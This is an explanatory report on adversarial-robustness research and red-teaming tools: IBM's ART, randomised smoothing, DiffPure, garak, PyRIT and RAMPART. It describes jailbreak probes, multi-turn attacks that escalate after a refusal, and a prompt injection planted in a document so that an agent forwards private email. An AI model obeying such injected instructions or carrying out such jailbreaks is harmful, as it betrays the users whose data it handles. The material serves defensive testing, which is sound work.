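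ART met the graduation requirements by December 2021, according to the LF AI & Data announcement, which said it had more than 2,800 stars and would gain a seat on the technical committee. The announcement lists fourteen organisations as contributors and users. Six of them were DARPA itself or participants in GARD, so DARPA's money probably helped ART meet the five-organisation requirement. Microsoft was also on the list, and its engineer Hyrum Anderson said that the company's Counterfit tool built on libraries like ART, which is better evidence that competitors share the code than its star count.

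The effect of the donation itself is hard to judge. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) reports that ART gained 728 stars in the year of the donation, 769 in the next and 702 in 2022, with no jump after either the donation or the graduation. The foundation gave ART an owner other than IBM, as well as legal help, marketing and project management. Money for maintenance came from DARPA, which funded IBM to extend the library, as an IBM manager told VentureBeat. IBM's Beat Buesser was still leading the project when it graduated.

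### The library in 2026

Owotogbe and colleagues examined 28 open-source tools for testing robustness. On 21 January 2026, only five had received any change to their main code in the previous 180 days. ART, which includes 74 attacks and 37 defences, was one of them. Comparable libraries, including Foolbox, TextAttack and CleverHans, which Google researchers helped to start, were all inactive by that measure. The typical tool in the study became inactive after about 3.4 years, whereas ART was still active and its first code dates from 2017. However, ART's maintainers took 173 days on average to close a reported issue, while the other four active projects averaged under 52.

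According to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, the newest release in June 2026 was still version 1.20.1, from July 2025. People and automated systems were downloading the library about 27,700 times a month. Recent versions have kept the library's original focus. NewReleases' *ART 1.19.0* lists two new evasion attacks and a detector for adversarial examples, and its *ART 1.20.0* lists support for newer object detectors and a new robustness score. Neither lists any addition for language models.

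ART's design is poorly suited to jailbreaks and prompt injection. Its classifier wrapper returns a probability for each class, so ART can count errors automatically, but a chatbot returns text that a person or another model has to judge. Only three of the 28 tools that Owotogbe and colleagues studied were mainly for large language models.

The defence department has its own version of ART, the Hardened Extensions of the Adversarial Robustness Toolkit, or HEART. IBM Research developed it for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a Pentagon programme that produces software for testing AI. HEART adapts a subset of ART's methods to work with the programme's other tools and includes a graphical application for people who write little code. Armory also has a successor, a simpler Python library that, according to GitHub's *armory-library*, makes GARD's techniques available to ordinary users.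 The latest version of the original testbed listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed* is a minor fix from more than two years ago.

ART itself has a software vulnerability, which releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 in versions up to 1.20.1. The flaw is in a component for Kubeflow, a system that runs machine-learning jobs in sequence. When the component loads a model file to test its robustness, it also accepts arbitrary Python objects in the file, so someone testing an untrusted model could run malicious code.

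## Two defences for image classifiers: randomised smoothing at Microsoft and DiffPure at NVIDIA

Adversarial training is an empirical defence: the only evidence for it is that attacks on it have failed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the model's answer. Microsoft Research worked on a certified defence for images in 2019 and 2020, and NVIDIA published an empirical one in 2022. Both defences add random noise to the image. The proofs behind Microsoft's work still hold, but NVIDIA's main figure for accuracy under attack fell by about 24 percentage points within a year.

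### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing got its standard form from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It turns any classifier into a more stable one:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add different random noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Let the classifier label every copy.
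3. Return the most common label, or give no answer if its lead over the next label could be due to chance.

The noise is much larger than the attacker's change. That change shifts every noisy copy of the picture, but only slightly compared with how widely the noise already scatters the copies, so most of them keep their label.

The guarantee measures a change by its $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit $\varepsilon$ in the adversarial training formula instead applies to each pixel value separately. With a norm of 1.0, an attacker could change one pixel value by all 255 brightness levels, 100 values by 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

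### Where the radius comes from

Take a classifier with only two classes, and let $p_A$ be the probability that it gives a noisy copy of the picture the label $A$. The attacker adds a change $\delta$. Nothing else is known about the classifier, so Cohen and colleagues look for the worst one possible: among all classifiers that give $A$ with probability $p_A$ before the change, which gives it least often afterwards? They prove that it is one whose two classes meet at a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For that classifier, the probability of $A$ after the change is

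$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations from its centre, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The vote still goes to $A$ as long as this probability exceeds one half, which happens whenever $\|\delta\|_2$ is smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

For example, let $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$. Since 90% of a bell curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations, $R = 0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. After a change of size 0.3, label $A$ still gets at least 75% of the votes. At 0.64, label $A$ ties with another label in the worst case, and beyond that the proof no longer applies.

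With more than two classes, the probability $p_B$ of the second most likely label also matters:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

If $p_A$ is 0.9 and the remaining votes are split among several labels, so that $p_B$ is only 0.05, the radius rises to about 0.73. Cohen and colleagues also proved that certifying a larger radius requires more information about the classifier than these two probabilities.

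The proof guarantees only that the answer will not change, and a wrong answer can be just as stable as a right one. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

### What the guarantee costs

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies of each picture to pick the likely label and another 100,000 to find a cautious lower limit for its probability. This leaves at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. The procedure took 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

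Classifying a picture is much faster without calculating a radius. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds per picture, but the classifier declined to answer 12% of the time, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies. An attacker could make the system keep declining by changing a picture, just within the radius, so that the vote comes close to a tie.

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, the best classifier for each radius gave these results:

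| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These classifiers had to be trained on noisy pictures. A classifier trained only on clean photographs does badly on the noisy copies, which makes $p_A$ small and the radius small or nonexistent.

### Microsoft's two additions

At Microsoft Research, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, combined smoothing with adversarial training. They first needed an attack on the vote itself. Cohen and colleagues had tried looking for a changed picture that fools the underlying classifier even after the addition of noise, and found this ineffective. The Microsoft researchers instead looked for the change that most lowers the average probability of the correct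 label $y$ over all the noisy copies:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\; -\log\, \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[F(x+\delta+\eta)_y\right]$$

$F(\cdot)_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label, and $\eta$ is the noise. The earlier attack took the logarithm for each copy and then averaged. The new attack averages the copies first and then takes the logarithm, and this order matters because it is closer to how the vote works.

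During training, the researchers used between one and eight noisy copies of each picture to estimate the direction of the attack, moved the picture in that direction, and trained the network on noisy versions of the result. They then certified the network with Cohen and colleagues' procedure, unchanged. The adversarial training makes the network more consistent on noisy pictures, which raises $p_A$ and so the radius the existing proof gives.

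On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%. The gains were larger on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. The last column adds training on ImageNet first and on extra unlabelled pictures:

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Salman and colleagues, 2019 | With extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 63% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% | 37% |
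| 1.75 | 10% | 24% | 25% |
| 2.25 | 4% | 16% | 16% |

Ordinary accuracy sometimes fell slightly. Ordinary adversarial training of the network, without the attack on the vote, gave noticeably worse certificates.

The second addition was for people who can't or don't want to retrain their existing classifier. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, adds a denoiser, a separate network that removes noise from each copy before it reaches the classifier. The denoiser only has to handle noise that the defender added and whose statistics the defender knows. It doesn't need to find or remove the attacker's change. The proof then covers the denoiser and the classifier together.

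The researchers got larger certified radii when they trained the denoiser to preserve the classifier's label for the clean picture as well as to restore the picture itself. With this added training, the denoised pictures contained strange artefacts. The training needs the classifier's gradients, so when the researchers treated the classifier as a black box, they used similar public classifiers to train the denoiser instead.

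At a radius of 0.5, a standard ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 4% without a denoiser, 31% with a denoiser trained on substitute classifiers, and 33% with one trained on the classifier itself. A classifier trained on noisy pictures from the start reached 52% in the same comparison, so leaving the model unchanged still meant much lower certified accuracy.

The researchers also tried the method on commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without access to the underlying models. They put a denoiser in front of each service and sent 100 noisy copies of each of 100 test pictures. The denoisers gave higher certified accuracy than smoothing alone on all four. The researchers suggested that providers could offer robust versions of their services in this way.

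Price would be an obstacle, because someone using such a service would pay for 100 queries to label one picture. Even 100 identical answers would certify a radius of only about 0.375 at the 0.1% error rate that Cohen and colleagues used and the $\sigma$ of 0.25 from this experiment. The Microsoft researchers said that their budget had limited them to 100 copies and that more would give larger radii.

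### DiffPure: washing the attack out

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to turn random noise into a realistic picture in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, a paper from NVIDIA and the California Institute of Technology, used one to clean pictures before classification. Their method, DiffPure, has two steps. It first mixes the suspect picture $x_a$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

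$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon$$

The time $t^*$ sets the amount of noise. As $t^*$ rises from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ falls and less of the original picture remains. The diffusion model then runs backwards from $t^*$ to 0 to remove the noise, which the researchers hoped would also remove the attack. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never makes the distributions of attacked and clean pictures less alike. This favours a large $t^*$, but too much noise destroys the object in the picture, and the diffusion model may then generate a different one. They used a $t^*$ of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet. They also proved a bound on how far the cleaned picture can be from the original, but it is not a certificate because it doesn't guarantee that the classifier will give both the same label.

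DiffPure's main attraction was that defenders could use it without knowing the attack in advance. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier kept 49.0% accuracy against the kind of change it was trained on, but 19.2% against changes limited in $\ell_2$ norm and 4.8% against an attack that distorts the picture's geometry. DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% against the same three attacks.

In its main test, which allowed changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, DiffPure classified 70.64% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The best adversarially trained rival with the same network design and no extra training data reached 65.24%. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 levels, DiffPure reached 40.93%, compared with 37.89% for the best rival. Nie and colleagues measured these scores on 512 randomly chosen pictures because the attacks took so much computation. They also warned that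 cleaning a picture took too long for real-time use.

### How the 70% fell

The test was serious by the standards of the time. Earlier purification defences had mostly been tested against attackers who could not see inside them or who used rough approximations. Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and tried to give it gradients through the whole cleaning process. That process runs a large network hundreds of times, and storing every intermediate result takes too much memory. They therefore used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory.

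In theory the adjoint method gives the exact gradient. In practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver, and Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that errors in it were weakening the attack. They instead calculated gradients through a shorter cleaning process with fewer steps, which fitted in memory. They also replaced AutoAttack with projected gradient descent, averaging the gradient over 20 random runs at each step, because DiffPure's noise makes any single run unreliable. With the same limit of 8 levels per pixel on CIFAR-10, the score depended heavily on the attack:

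| Attack on DiffPure | How the attacker got the gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, by Nie and colleagues | adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Simple approximation, by Lee and Kim | treats cleaning as if it left the picture unchanged | 81.45% |
| Gradient descent, by Lee and Kim | adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack, by Lee and Kim | shorter cleaning process | 63.60% |
| Gradient descent, by Lee and Kim | shorter cleaning process | 46.84% |

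Only the lowest figure is a useful estimate of robustness, since a real attacker would choose the best attack. It is well below the 65.24% that the competing adversarially trained model had scored under AutoAttack, and close to the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, though the attacks differed. Other defences fell further under the stronger test. GDMP, a similar diffusion method, dropped from 75.59% to 24.06%, and DISCO dropped from 47.18% to zero.

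Kang, Song and Li (2023) presented another attack in *DiffAttack*. A gradient passed back through thousands of layers can shrink to nothing or grow out of control. They therefore gave the attack a second goal, which was to push the half-cleaned picture at many intermediate steps away from the noisy picture at the matching point. This gave the attacker useful information from those steps. They also saved memory by recalculating one stretch of the process at a time. Their attack lowered accuracy by over 20 points more than the best earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, and by over 10 points more on ImageNet.

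In the original DiffPure paper, Nie and colleagues found that accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86% when they removed the random steps from the cleaning process. They took this as evidence that randomness makes the defence stronger. But randomness also makes attacks harder to calculate, and the later results suggest that this explains at least part of the difference.

The figure has stayed low in more careful tests. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used exact gradients and also found that DiffPure and GDMP did worse than first claimed. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a replacement for DiffPure, puts DiffPure at 41% to 46%, depending on how the diffusion model removes the noise and in how many steps. That is still much better than an undefended classifier, but it is no longer the improvement on adversarial training that it appeared to be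 in 2022.

### What a proof is worth next to a test

CIFAR-10 allows a rough comparison between the two kinds of evidence. The DiffPure test let an attack change each value in a picture by up to 8 levels, which gives an $\ell_2$ norm of at most about 1.74. A classifier with a certified radius of 1.75 therefore resists every attack that the test allowed. The 2019 classifiers of Salman and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 24% at that radius, while DiffPure had an accuracy of 46.84% in the test by Lee and Kim. The certified figure probably understates how well those classifiers would do in the DiffPure test, because the radius also covers many changes that the test did not permit. A better attack could lower the DiffPure figure but not the certified one, apart from the small statistical error in estimating the probabilities.

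The comparison is worse for smoothing on large pictures. A change of 4 levels to every value in a typical ImageNet picture, the limit in NVIDIA's test, has a norm of about 6. The largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet table was 3, and only 12% of pictures reached it. A radius of 0.5 allows a change of only about a third of one brightness level per value when spread evenly over the whole picture.

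A sticker on a road sign changes the image by far more than any of these radii. Choosing between the methods means weighing randomised smoothing's weak but lasting guarantee against DiffPure's stronger result, which later research may lower. The proof is worth more where one failure would be serious and the attacker can make only tiny changes, but few practical threats fit that description.

### Shared benchmarks and the position in 2026

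Nie and colleagues could compare DiffPure with its rivals because RobustBench already published a ranking of robust image classifiers, all tested with AutoAttack. Universities and public money did much to build RobustBench. The acknowledgements in *RobustBench* (2020) list German research agencies, the US National Science Foundation and US military research offices, but none of the five companies. It has still given company researchers a common way to compare defences. In NVIDIA's comparison, for example, the strongest ImageNet rival with the same network design was an adversarially trained classifier that Salman and others had published in 2020.

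AutoAttack, the shared test, works well on a fixed classifier but is unreliable for one that adds random noise, as the gap between 63.60% and 46.84% showed. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), a newer purification method, acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences. Its evaluation still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, so that the results can be compared with those for adversarial training. That is understandable, but a stronger attack would probably lower the score. A benchmark can make an inflated score look official if its test does not suit the defence.

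Better tests also require a lot of computing. In a limited experiment on a weaker diffusion purifier with only 9 steps, *Keep It Real* (2025) estimated worst-case accuracy at 14.1%. The attack took two days on two high-end graphics processors. Small laboratories and many reviewers may not have the computing power to check a company's claim this way.

By 2026, image classifiers had become more robust to attack, but the problem was not solved. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones, calls RobustBench the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness. It finds that the newest robust models are closer than earlier ones to matching ordinary models' accuracy on unaltered pictures, but that the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories to CIFAR-10's ten.

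Researchers continue to work on both defences. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) builds on a successor to Microsoft's denoiser, a certified defence that removes the noise with a diffusion model, as NVIDIA's DiffPure does. For empirical defences like DiffPure, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purifiers rarely restore the clean picture and mostly smooth the attacker's change into something more regular. It also explains why the simple approximation in the table above did so badly. An attacker can ignore a filter such as JPEG compression when calculating gradients because it returns nearly the same picture, but a diffusion purifier substantially changes even a clean picture.

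The code for both Microsoft papers is public, and other researchers have built on it. The researchers ran the commercial test of denoised smoothing themselves, and NVIDIA's team ruled out real-time use for DiffPure as it stood. Randomised smoothing and DiffPure have influenced how researchers design and test defences more than they have influenced products.

### Why neither defence carries over to language models

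Smoothing depends on adding a little noise to the input. A pixel can become 1% brighter without changing what the picture shows, but no word is 1% different from "send". A defender could add noise to a model's numerical representations of words, but a radius measured there would not match any natural limit on what an attacker may write. Cohen and colleagues proved that, without further knowledge of the classifier, their guarantee covers exactly the changes inside an $\ell_2$ ball, and adding a paragraph to an email is not a small change of that sort. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes how other kinds of noise can certify other kinds of change, but someone would still have to decide which changes to a text count as small.

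Voting is also harder for chatbots and agents. A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so the defender can count how often it picks each one. A chatbot asked the same question 100 times may give 100 differently worded answers, and an agent may take different actions in a different order. Voting could still work for a narrow question, such as whether a message contains an injected instruction, but it would protect only the detector and not the assistant behind it.

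DiffPure has a different problem. To the extent that it works, it does so because the attack is faint detail and the object is large structure, so noise can destroy the attack and leave the object. When an email tells an assistant to forward someone's private mail, the attack is a clear sentence, and a purifier that preserved the email's meaning would preserve the instruction too. Removing it means deciding which sentences the assistant should obey, and that depends on who wrote them and what the user asked for.

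## Tools for testing models: Microsoft's PyRIT and RAMPART and NVIDIA's garak

Developers of chatbots and agents have no proof that their systems are robust, so they mostly learn how the systems fail by attacking them. Doing this by hand is slow. To check for one kind of harm in one interface, a tester has to try many approaches and repeat each one, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Microsoft and NVIDIA have released free tools that send the attacks and score the answers, though sending attacks has turned out to be much easier to automate than scoring answers.

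### Counterfit, for classifiers

Microsoft's AI red team used to write separate scripts to attack individual models. It turned them into a general tool, Counterfit, which Microsoft released in 2021. Counterfit is a command-line program that runs published attacks from other libraries, including TextAttack and IBM's ART. Microsoft designed it for security professionals, so its commands resemble those of Metasploit, a program that security testers use to break into ordinary computer systems.

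The tester connects Counterfit to a model, chooses an attack, and either keeps the default settings or tries random ones. Counterfit logs the attempts. An organisation with many models can scan them all and rescan them after a fix. Microsoft's red team used the tool to replay techniques from the Threat Matrix, the predecessor of MITRE's ATLAS, against the company's own services.

By 2024 Microsoft had found that Counterfit did not meet its needs for generative AI. A chatbot can fail by producing offensive or invented content as well as by leaking data, and it may handle text, images and audio.

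### One garak probe, from prompt to score

garak, the Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit, was already public when Microsoft announced its own replacement for Counterfit. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, most of them at NVIDIA, modelled it on Nmap, a program that finds the machines on a network by sending them data and analysing the replies. They wanted security teams with little experience of machine learning to be able to use it.

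One of garak's tests concerns coding assistants, which sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker can register the invented name and put malware in the package, so that the next programmer who follows the advice installs it. The test runs like this:

1. The harness, which coordinates the run, reads the user's settings, selects the probe for this weakness and pairs it with a suitable detector.
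2. The generator connects garak to the system under test. This can be a model from a provider such as OpenAI, or any Python function that takes text and returns text.
3. The probe supplies the prompts, which in this case ask for help with code. Some probes send thousands.
4. A buff, if the user has chosen one, rewrites each prompt, for example by paraphrasing it or translating it into another language and back. A model that handles the original well may fail on the variant.
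5. The generator passes the prompts to the system, and garak records the answers.
6. The detector looks up every recommended package in a public index. If a package is missing, the answer counts as a failure.
7. garak logs each prompt, answer and verdict, copies the failures into a separate file, and produces a web page that ranks the probes by failure rate.

The score is the share of answers that the detector marked as failures. As Derczynski and colleagues describe the lookup, it misses an invented package name if an attacker has already registered that name, because the package then exists.

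Other detectors are cruder or harder to check. One jailbreak tells the model to announce its new unrestricted character, and the detector just searches the answer for that announcement. For toxic language, garak uses a trained classifier. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that keyword detectors catch only the failure they were written for, and that measuring any detector's accuracy may require people to label answers from each new model.

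Most of garak's probes use fixed lists of prompts, which developers can train their models to resist. garak therefore also has a small language model that converses with the target to try to provoke toxic replies. garak's developers trained it on conversations in which people had provoked such replies. In tests on seven models, the share of toxic replies ranged from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT, an older open model. The developers collected at most 100 replies from each model, so the 1.0% represents a single reply. garak also saves successful attempts, and users can retrain the attacking model on them.

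The 2024 version worked only in English and did not test the wider system, for example, whether an application runs code it should not. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* reports that the tool covers more than 120 categories of vulnerability.

### PyRIT's loop

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, began in 2022 as scripts that Microsoft's red team wrote while testing generative AI. Microsoft released it in February 2024 for security professionals and machine-learning engineers. It automates more of the attack than garak's fixed probes do, but a person has to decide what to attack and how.

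The tester starts with a target and a dataset of harmful requests or templates for generating them. PyRIT can use a language model to write more. It combines the requests with known jailbreaks, sends them to the target, and passes the answers to a scoring engine, which is either a trained classifier or another language model with instructions for judging the answer. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge can return a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, or a number between 0 and 1.

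A single-turn attack ends there, but in a multi-turn attack PyRIT uses the score to choose its next message and continues until it reaches the tester's goal or a limit. If the target refuses a direct request, for instance, the attacking model can approach the subject more gradually. PyRIT stores the whole exchange in its memory so the tester can study it later.

In one exercise on a Copilot product, Microsoft's team generated several thousand prompts and scored the answers in hours instead of weeks. Microsoft did not report how many of the flaws it found were real or how many a human tester would have found. It describes PyRIT as a way to locate weak spots that a person should then investigate, and says manual testing is still needed to find blind spots.

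The toolkit has since become easier to use. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT*, version 1.2.1 includes a command-line scanner for repeatable tests and a graphical interface. The toolkit can test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and it can operate a complete application through a web browser.

### RAMPART: attacks as software tests

Security researchers usually run PyRIT after a system is built. RAMPART, which Microsoft released in May 2026, is for engineers who are still building the system. They write RAMPART tests for pytest, a common tool for testing Python programs. Many software teams run such tests automatically whenever someone changes the code, a practice known as continuous integration, and reject changes that fail. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* recommends turning each weakness that a red team finds into a RAMPART test, so that a later change cannot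 reintroduce it unnoticed.

According to Microsoft's *Overview*, the engineers write an adapter, a piece of code that connects RAMPART to their agent. A test of the email attack described earlier could then run as follows:

1. RAMPART plants an instruction in a place the agent reads, such as a document in a OneDrive folder.
2. A driver sends the agent an ordinary request, such as to summarise the folder. The driver can use a fixed request or have a language model write one.
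3. The agent reads the document and acts.
4. An evaluator checks whether the agent used its tool for sending email.
5. If it did, RAMPART marks the run as unsafe. If not, the run is safe.

The evaluator only establishes whether something happened. In an attack, a forbidden action makes the run unsafe. RAMPART also has probes, which check for good behaviour, so there the expected action makes the run safe. (In garak, a probe is an attack.)

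Checking for a tool call is more reliable than judging prose because the agent either called the tool or did not, but the check depends on what the adapter can access. RAMPART labels each result by whether the test had access to the agent's tool calls, to both the calls and their effects, or only to the written reply. A test of the reply alone could miss an agent that sends the email and then writes a harmless summary.

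RAMPART is also narrow so far. It came with only one attack, indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection. The package index entry for Microsoft's *RAMPART* lists a single release, 0.1.0.

### When does an unpredictable agent pass?

RAMPART can repeat a test because an agent may resist an attack on one run and obey it on the next. An ordinary software test needs only one run because it gives the same result every time. Microsoft gives the example of a rule that an action must be safe in at least 80% of runs.

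Suppose the test runs ten times and passes if at least eight runs are safe. An agent that is safe 70% of the time should fail, but its chance of passing is

$$\sum_{k=8}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{10-k}\approx 0.38$$

This adds the chances of exactly eight safe runs (23%), nine (12%) and ten (3%). An agent that is safe 80% of the time, which is just good enough, passes only 68% of the time. Ten runs are too few to tell these two agents apart.

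RAMPART's actual rule is different. Microsoft's *CI Integration*, a guide for engineers, gives an example with ten runs and a threshold of 0.8. The group passes only if at least 80% of the runs are safe and none is unsafe. The code in Microsoft's *API Reference* applies both conditions, so a group with nine safe runs and one unsafe run fails, while a group with eight safe runs and two that crashed passes. The threshold only determines how many runs may end without a clear result.

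The two rules treat the same agents very differently:

| How often the agent is really safe | Passes if 8 of 10 runs are safe | Passes if no run is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38% | 3% |
| 80% | 68% | 11% |
| 90% | 93% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 90% |

Under the rule in the code, an agent that is safe 80% of the time fails about 89% of the time, because at least one of its ten runs is usually unsafe. This is sensible if the unsafe action is sending a stranger someone's passport number. But an engineer who has read only the 80% rule may think the test is broken, or run it again until it passes. Microsoft's *pytest Integration* adds to the confusion by saying that the threshold allows for agents that are not perfectly consistent. The signal that pytest sends to the build system is stricter still, because it reports a failure if any single run fails, and RAMPART leaves it unchanged.

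The number of runs also affects the two rules differently. With a true 80% rule, more runs give a more accurate verdict. Over 100 runs, the agent that is safe 70% of the time would pass only about 2% of the time. If no run may be unsafe, more runs make the test harder to pass. An agent that is safe 99% of the time fails about 10% of ten-run tests and 63% of hundred-run tests. Teams that use this rule need to set the number of runs in advance and keep it the same to compare results from month to month.

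A test with fewer runs is weaker. A sample in the documentation uses three runs with a threshold of 0.8, so all three must be safe, since two out of three is 67%. An agent that is safe 70% of the time would pass about a third of these tests. Even ten safe runs out of ten are weak evidence about rare failures, because an agent that fails 26% of the time would achieve that in about one test in twenty. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 safe runs in a row, for each attack and each change to the code.

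One alternative is to require statistical evidence. *pytest-repeated*, a small independent add-on listed on PyPI, the public Python package index, passes a test only if the results would be unlikely for a system that just meets the minimum. In its own example, the minimum is 90% and the system works 95% of the time. That system will probably pass with 1,000 runs and probably fail with 50, where its chance of passing is about 28% by a standard calculation. The stricter rule protects against lucky passes, but each run takes time and costs money because it calls a language model.

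Each of these calculations covers one fixed attack, or one fixed way of generating it, so none of them shows how well the agent would resist an adaptive attack.

### When the judge is wrong

The calculations also assume that the tool always recognises a failure. Suppose it scores 1,000 answers, of which 50 are real failures, and its detector is right 90% of the time. It catches 45 of the 50 failures, but it also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 harmless answers, or 95. The tool therefore reports 140 failures, a rate of 14%, when the true rate is 5%. Only about a third of the flagged answers are real failures.

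If $p$ is the true failure rate, $s$ is the share of real failures that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, the reported rate is

$$r = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

With $s=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, a perfect model would appear to fail 10% of the time. A model with a true rate of 10% would score 18%, so it would look only slightly worse than one with a true rate of 5%, although it fails twice as often. Anyone who knows $s$ and $f$ can recover the true rate:

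$$p=\frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, this gives $(0.14-0.1)/(0.9-0.1)=0.05$. But $s$ and $f$ can change with the attack and the model, and people have to label a sample of answers by hand to estimate them.

Brokman and colleagues, at Fujitsu Research, did this for four open-source scanners in 2024. They tested garak, PyRIT, Meta's CyberSecEval and a tool from the company Giskard on four language models, and labelled more than 1,000 answers themselves. The tools came with very different numbers of prompts and reported very different results. The last column shows what each reported for jailbreaks of OpenAI's GPT-4o:

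| Scanner | Prompts used | Main way of judging answers | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 3,947 | matching words | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 1,008 | matching patterns | 49% |
| PyRIT | 330 | language model | 9% |
| Giskard | 190 | language model | 8% |

A company that ran only Giskard could have concluded that GPT-4o resisted more than nine in ten jailbreaks, while one that ran garak would have thought that most succeeded. The judges' mistakes explain only part of this gap, since the largest margin of error Brokman and colleagues found for these four results was about 17 percentage points, for garak. The choice of prompts probably explains most of the gap.

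They judged garak's coverage the broadest and its attacks the most effective, but found that its detectors made the most serious errors, missing or misjudging successful attacks up to 37% of the time. Those errors weaken the finding about effectiveness, which relied on the same detectors.

Some errors were simple word-matching failures. One rule treated an answer as a refusal because it contained the word "unethical", although the model had offered to produce unethical content. Another missed a successful jailbreak because the model left out a colon. Language models used as judges made subtler mistakes. One classified part of an answer as harmful but passed the whole answer because another part contained a refusal. In another case, the software applied a made-up requirement that the assistant offer users a reporting mechanism, and failed a good refusal for not meeting it.

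Brokman and colleagues considered PyRIT's judges the most reliable, but this ranking calls for caution. They list a margin of error of 0.01% for PyRIT on one set of 310 prompts, although a single wrong verdict would be 0.3%. The 0.01% and several similar figures may be fractions misprinted as percentages. For PyRIT's 20 multi-turn attacks, the margin reached 22.7% on one model. All four tools have changed since the second half of 2024, so the figures describe old versions.

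### PyRIT on agents

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and the OWASP AI Exchange, a project that publishes security guidance, assessed how well PyRIT tests agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) rates it at over 95% for automating core red-team work, 90% for fitting into software development, 80% for testing how an agent responds to malicious prompts, 40% for checking what the whole system does, and 30% for reporting. These percentages are better read as the assessors' judgements than as measurements, since they are not shares of attacks found.

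PyRIT scored low for whole systems because it reads the model's replies but has no built-in way to see which tools an agent used or what it stored in its memory. It can prompt an agent to make an unauthorised payment, but it can't confirm that the payment went through. It also can't test several agents working together. RAMPART, released a few weeks before the assessment, fills part of this gap for teams that write an adapter, because its evaluators can check tool calls and their effects.

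The assessment also found that PyRIT depends heavily on expert users. They must choose the attack strategy, keep the prompts up to date, connect the tool to unusual systems and find a model that will write the attacks, because many well-known models refuse. Microsoft offers training courses to help.

### Use outside the two companies

The best evidence that PyRIT is used outside Microsoft is its inclusion in BlackIce, a free package of 14 security-testing tools that the data company Databricks announced in January 2026. The package saves testers from installing each tool separately. The Cloud Security Alliance also says that other model developers use PyRIT extensively, but doesn't name them. PyRIT's GitHub stars rose from 1,848 in October 2024 to 2,851 in September 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, though stars are weak evidence of use.

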